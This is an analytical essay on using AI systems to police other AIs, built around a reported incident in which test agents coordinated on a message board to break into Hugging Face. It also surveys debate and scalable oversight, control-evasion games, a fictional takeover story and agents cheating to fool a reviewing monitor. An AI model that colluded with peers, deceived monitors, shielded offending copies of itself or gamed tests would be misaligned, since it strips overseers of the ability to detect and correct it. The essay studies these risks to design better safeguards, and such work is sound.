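| 27 June | A security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after an outage | OpenAI took the repository offline, and testing resumed on 7 July |
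| 13 July | Hugging Face was responding to the intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in a later test | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

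In the watchdog's formula, b should be the chance that people both believe a report and act on it. The alerts of late May and 27 June were accurate, but the agents' activity continued after both. A self-interested watchdog that knew this history would estimate b at well below the two-thirds it needed in the example.

### Bystanders and police

None of these agents had the job of policing the others. They had no instructions to report misconduct, no obvious way to do so and nothing to gain from it. In the formula, R was close to zero, while agents that kept quiet got help with an exercise that many of them couldn't otherwise pass. A selfish agent with no loyalty to the others would still have stayed silent. The attack is therefore good evidence of how rarely AI bystanders volunteer information, but not of how often appointed watchdogs would.

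The set-up also made bad behaviour more likely, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the agents to hack something. CyberScoop reports that in OpenAI's later tests, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI also ran its automatic review system over records of the attack and found that it would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is mildly encouraging, because a system assigned to flag misconduct did so when 1,200 bystanders had not. But the system reviewed the records after the attack, when the agents could not talk to it. A system monitoring them during the attack could have read the offers of help and appeals to the common good on the message board, and might have been swayed by them.

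The agents that joined the board during the attack show how effective such appeals might be. METR had AI analysts classify why 100 agents joined in the busiest hour. Nearly all wanted information about the examiner, a quarter were following an assignment or division of labour, and about a fifth wanted to help their peers. METR didn't check these classifications carefully, but if they are roughly right, most agents joined because the group offered something useful for their own exercise. An enforcer whose own task doesn't depend on the suspects would be harder to recruit this way.

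Enforcement often ends with shutting an AI down, so an enforcer AI might also keep quiet to save the offender. This would be an example of peer preservation, in which a model acts to protect another from shutdown. The agents on the message board did nearly the opposite. They helped each other a great deal, but they also urged each other to take risks that could end their own runs. One told another to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". They were loyal to the group's project and gave little weight to individual members' survival, so threats of deletion would do little to break that loyalty, as with copies of the paperclip AI.

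### When the investigator is a copy of the suspect

The closest thing to AI police in this case was a group of AI agents that analysed the records after the attack. The records were far too long for three people to read, so METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to run the agents. The agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

METR found that the analysts often took the point of view of the agent they were investigating. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked by METR to review the case, suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying because the other agents on the board had approved the submission, though their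 approval didn't excuse the deception.

Neither analyst told an outright lie, and METR has no specific evidence that they played down the deception on purpose, though it isn't confident that it would have caught them if they had. Incompetence is a reasonable explanation, since the analysts also made mistakes that didn't help the suspects: they overlooked large amounts of data and invented differences between two sets of records. But they might also have been lenient because they were reading the thoughts of agents very like themselves, at great length and in the agents' own terms.

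Researchers could help to separate these explanations by planting offences in a set of records, then giving the records to GPT-5.6 Sol and to an equally capable model from another developer. If Sol missed more of the offences by its own copies than the other developer's model did, but did just as well on offences by other models, that would point to favouritism or a shared blind spot. If Sol could describe the missed offences accurately when the researchers removed any sign of who had committed them, favouritism would be the better explanation. The researchers would also need to test what happens when the suspect can talk to the investigator and offer it something.

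Even without such results, the attack suggests some simple precautions. Enforcer AIs should run on a different model from the AIs they police and have no access to those AIs' message boards. They also need a clear way to reach a human, which the agents in July believed they didn't have. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. An automatic pause would make reporting worthwhile even when the people on call are inclined to let the test continue, as they were on 27 June.

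## Can people tell whether the enforcer AIs are doing their job?

When one AI analyst's account of the Hugging Face attack looked doubtful, METR asked another to review it. METR could have kept adding AI reviewers, but that wouldn't have shown whether the last one was right. A chain of AI reviewers is useful only if it ends in something people can verify for themselves.

### Where the chain can end

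People can sometimes check an enforcer AI's work without trusting any AI. For example, stolen credentials tied OpenAI's agents to the attack, and people can compare two passwords themselves. An enforcer AI that accuses another of planting malicious code can point to the lines and show what they do. People who stage an offence to test an enforcer already know what it should find. A short program can check a mathematical proof that no person could have found.

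Long or technical evidence is harder for people to check. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems reliably when they may be more capable than their supervisors. One of its main methods is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this competition can bring out information the judge would otherwise miss.

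Suppose an enforcer AI reports that 10,000 pages of logs contain no sign of a break-in, and a second AI earns a reward for proving the report wrong. The second AI names a suspicious entry, and the first offers an innocent explanation. The second then points to a line that contradicts the explanation, so the judge has to read that line rather than all 10,000 pages.

Theorists have proved that some forms of debate work under stated conditions. One known danger is an obfuscated argument, in which a false claim rests on so many steps that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty one. Debate can settle a dispute only if it narrows to a question the judge can decide, so Karnofsky's worry about who referees between two AIs still applies.

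### A society that audits its auditors

One alignment researcher wrote a story about a society that checks its AIs very carefully and still loses control. AI systems run the factories, design the robots, invest the money and plan the wars. People soon can't judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they judge by results. Their savings grow, the products sell, and their cities survive in war games.

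At first, people catch the failures. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent but fictitious earnings. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages leaving it so that everything looks fine. People respond by penalising AIs for any fraud that comes to light later and by watching the city from satellites.

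People then audit the auditors and check each camera against a hundred others. When untraceable drones threaten to rob, kidnap and extort people, new rules and surveillance ensure that someone is held responsible for every attack, and the cities become fairly safe. AI law enforcement therefore succeeds by every measure people have. But it now depends on interactions among automated companies, regulators and police that no human understands, and no country can stop to investigate without falling behind its military rivals.

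At first, watchdog AIs can explain why a harmless-looking change is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. Later, people can't tell real warnings from false ones. Some auditors say there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always say there is a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand. When people take a factory apart, they can't tell what the machines inside are for. In the end, machines seize the sensors and data centres, stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and fill the records with perfect news that mentions none of this.

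Each AI in this story pursues results that people will rate highly afterwards, and the surest way to get high ratings is to take control of them, so the AIs don't need a hidden goal. A reader asked why no inspector AI would collect a huge reward by exposing the plan. The author replied that exposure works whenever people can understand the evidence, so the plan must still not look clearly bad after somebody has pointed out every catch. The chance that people believe a report, b in the watchdog's formula, would then be so low that even a loyal watchdog couldn't help.

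The author doesn't expect events to go this way. In the story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he puts each of these at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations. He finds it especially unrealistic that the AIs' aims would all be natural extensions of what their training rewarded. The story also takes about three years, but he thinks people would probably have longer, with AI helping them to solve alignment.

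The story is still useful because its society avoids most of the usual mistakes and its checks fail anyway. But it assumes that the world becomes more complex faster than people can build tools to understand it. People could also refuse to build factories they can't inspect, though that would mean less growth and military strength.

### What a falling crime rate would mean

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument about law enforcement, without using fiction, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk to other researchers. He expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AIs and even ordinary police work. He also expects decisions to be too fast for people, and parties to a conflict to often deliberately complicate it. He thinks good AI will restrain bad AI in hopeful futures too, but everyone will then have to trust the AIs doing the restraining.

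Christiano also describes a problem with training AIs on the offences that people catch. Suppose an AI disables a server to hide its mistakes, and people discover this and train it not to do it again. The AI may learn to leave servers alone, or it may learn to tamper only when nobody will ever find out, and Christiano thinks it is unclear which it would learn. Recorded offences would fall either way, so a government that saw recorded AI crime drop by 90% after a year of strict enforcement couldn't tell from that figure whether its AIs had become honest or just better at avoiding detection.

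Good behaviour in quiet times may also be a poor guide to behaviour in a crisis. If each AI behaves because it expects the others to stop a revolt, a war could change that expectation by making it harder for people to notice and fix problems. A few AIs might then start seizing what they can, and others might join once the revolt looked likely to succeed. Christiano put the chance of outcomes like these in the tens of per cent, and he expected laboratory experiments to give clear warnings if the danger was real.

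### A harm that would show in five years

Critics of AI policing also ask how people should choose between two AIs that agree on everything people can check but disagree on something people can't. An AI might learn a fact from vast experience and be able to justify it only by pointing to that experience.

Suppose a government wants to install a new AI system to run its power grid. One enforcer AI clears the new system, but another predicts that it will seize control of the grid in five years. Both enforcers make the same predictions about everything in the next three months.

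Defenders of AI policing suggest looking for an earlier point at which the predictions differ. The government could ask both enforcers to describe the grid in 30 months. If the answers match, it asks about 45 months, and if they don't, about 15. Six questions of this kind, which can be asked in an afternoon, narrow the first disagreement to within a month. The government then has to wait until that month to see which enforcer is right, which could take four months or nearly five years.

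Searching for causes may work better than searching for dates. The pessimistic enforcer might say that the system contains a hidden instruction that takes effect on a certain day. Engineers could then run a copy of the system with its clock set forward, which would settle the question unless the copy realised it was in a test. But the two enforcers might agree about every line of the code and disagree only about how the system will behave once it meets rivals, laws and machines that don't exist yet, and nobody can test that today.

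The defenders' other reply is that AIs will build up track records, and people will choose the advisers that turn out to be right. Track records are a good way to weed out incompetent enforcers, but they are much less useful against a patient liar. If one in ten of an enforcer's clearances is wrong on average, it has only about a 0.003% chance of getting 100 in a row right. But an enforcer that lies only about the power grid, and is honest about everything people will soon check, has the same perfect record as an honest one. If the government thought there was a 10% chance it had bought such an enforcer, 100 correct clearances wouldn't change that figure.

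A track record on long-term predictions also takes years to build. If developers replace their models every six months, a model that makes a five-year prediction will be ten generations old by the time anyone can check the prediction.

The defenders are right that people can eventually check most claims, with some effort, and that is enough for most police work. If a city's fraud-detecting AI misses a swindle, the city can buy a different system. But after a successful AI takeover, nobody would be able to choose a better enforcer.

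The government could install the new system in one region first and keep manual controls everywhere. That would limit the damage from an AI that acts early, but an AI could instead behave well until the engineers who know how to use the manual controls have retired. The government could also reject any system that any enforcer objects to, but the sceptical auditors in the story show that this could mean rejecting every system.

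### Supervising a more capable AI

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which a supervisor tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping, and measured how success depended on the gap in ability.

They expressed the gap in points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, as a rough measure of general ability. The table gives their estimates for a target that starts 400 points above the supervisor in general ability.

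| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is hardly better than those for the other games, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

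The estimates already allow for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each succeed 80% of the time have a 51% chance overall. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game, and most of these chains still failed about nine times out of ten.

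Some of their other results are more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, supervisors gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Debate, for example, stronger judges chose better between debaters, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more, but mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the auditor than weaker models' were. Designers of AI police could therefore look for tasks in which ability helps the supervisor more than the suspect.

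The games are much simpler than police work. The models were instructed to deceive, and the company they tried to escape from was fictional. An enforcer might do much better than the table suggests if it had full logs and a month to investigate, or much worse if the rogue AI had prepared for years. The percentages are poor forecasts, but they are reasonable evidence that supervision gets harder as the gap grows.

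Supervision also has to keep working. If each new generation of AI has a probability p of escaping control, and a generation lasts for a time τ, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p).

With a new generation every six months and a 10% risk each time, that takes about 3.3 years. With a 1% risk, it takes about 34 years.

### Work that comes with a test

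AI systems can already do useful safety work when people have a good way to measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of AI models. These included deception, flattery, invented facts and giving in to users who try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

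Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour and send the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents knew which tests they had to improve on but never saw the questions. The researchers also held back one test that the agents could not access at all.

The top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten faults, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat theirs on every fault. This comparison favours the agents, because they could make about 150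 attempts while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

The researchers then had a weaker model work on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index of ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about models much further apart in ability.

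A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the agents' reasoning and caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from this cheating.

The 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitor caught, and a monitor that is a copy of the suspect may share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The hidden test is therefore more reassuring than the monitor. People chose it, the agents couldn't tamper with it, and a model could pass it only by behaving better, at least in the ways it measured.

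### Work without a test

Many of the judgements people would want from enforcer AIs have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Logs can show whether an agent entered Hugging Face's servers, but whether a model would join a coup if it had the chance is a fuzzy question, and nobody can safely give it the chance to find out.

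Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that AIs doing research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of them is scheming. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AIs also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would show the model being examined that it is in a test. Future safety arguments might also use concepts that people can't understand.

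People can draw the wrong conclusion from a body of research even when each study is sound. Suppose they start with a 50% suspicion that a new model is a schemer, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the suspicion falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies worthless, the suspicion should be about 5%, some fifty times higher. Such shared assumptions are harder to find when an AI writes a thousand studies instead of ten.

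Scientists can usually recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Many nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and nobody died from this mistake. If people wrongly judge a powerful AI to be safe, they might not be able to run another experiment.

This argument is about what could happen and isn't based on an experiment. It is consistent with the success of Chen and colleagues' agents, which worked only on faults that people could measure. But it is a strong reason not to base trust in an enforcer on a large volume of AI-written reassurance. Current models also give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task 29% of the time.

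Checks by people and AI together have already missed serious faults. After Claude models broke into real companies in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. These tests are sensible, but they cover a fault that Anthropic already knows about.

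People can look for unknown faults by reading a model's written reasoning, as the monitor in Chen and colleagues' study did. According to The Stack, OpenAI warned in September 2026 that this was substantially harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its earlier models.

### What a trustworthy enforcer must do

An enforcer AI needs to report honestly what it found, what it didn't examine and how confident it is, even when the report reflects badly on it or the company that made it. For example, if it overlooked an intrusion for a week, it needs to report that.

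An enforcer that can break into computers or shut them down also needs restraint. It should stay within its warrant, ask before following a suspect into a hospital's computers, stop when the responsible people tell it to, and give up access it no longer needs.

Obedience is more complicated, because the person giving the orders may be acting wrongly. Suppose a president tells the enforcers to shut down the opposition's computers before an election, or the head of an AI company tells them to ignore a break-in by the company's own model. An enforcer that obeys whoever runs it will comply. It should obey lawful authority instead, but if it decides for itself which orders are lawful, people are relying on it for another fuzzy judgement.

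For drastic actions, a government could require signatures from both a judge and a senior police officer, and use a simple program to verify them before granting the enforcer access. The president would then have to win over both officials. This wouldn't protect against officials who conspire, or against an enforcer that could break the program.

An enforcer AI doesn't need to share human values in every respect. For example, it doesn't need good opinions about art or the economy. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) describes a narrower arrangement for computer programming, in which AI agents propose changes and accountable people have the final say on any change that alters an important decision. Such decisions are rare, so people don't have to review every change.

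Police could work the same way. An enforcer might examine a million events a day and bring 20 proposed shutdowns to human officers, who could study each one. This gives people real control over what the enforcer does, but much less over what it doesn't report. A disloyal enforcer could protect an accomplice by keeping it off the list.

Officers could also review a random sample of one in every thousand events that the enforcer dismissed. A single hidden event would escape review 99.9% of the time, but if a plot needed 500 such events, there would be about a 39% chance that officers reviewed at least one. They would still have to recognise it as part of a plot.

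Honesty is the hardest requirement to replace with a procedure, because people can veto an action an enforcer AI proposes, but they can't object when it withholds information they don't know exists. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", and they haven't solved it. Honesty is narrower than full alignment, since an AI could in principle report truthfully while wanting terrible things. Such an AI could still be useful as a source of information if it had no power to act, but it would be a bad choice to put in charge of enforcement.

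A government could have some AIs report and others carry out orders that people have approved. It would then have to test the AIs together as well as individually, because Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

These narrower requirements are probably enough for enforcers that are about as capable as people and that back their accusations with evidence people can check. An enforcer far more capable than people would have to be honest even where nobody could catch it lying, and establishing that it is may be no easier than establishing that it is fully aligned.

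Governments could measure how well their officers can check an enforcer AI's work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. A government could plant errors in some of an enforcer's reports on break-ins that specialists had already solved, then have ordinary officers review the reports. If the officers missed most of the errors, their approval of the enforcer's other reports would be little evidence that those reports were accurate.
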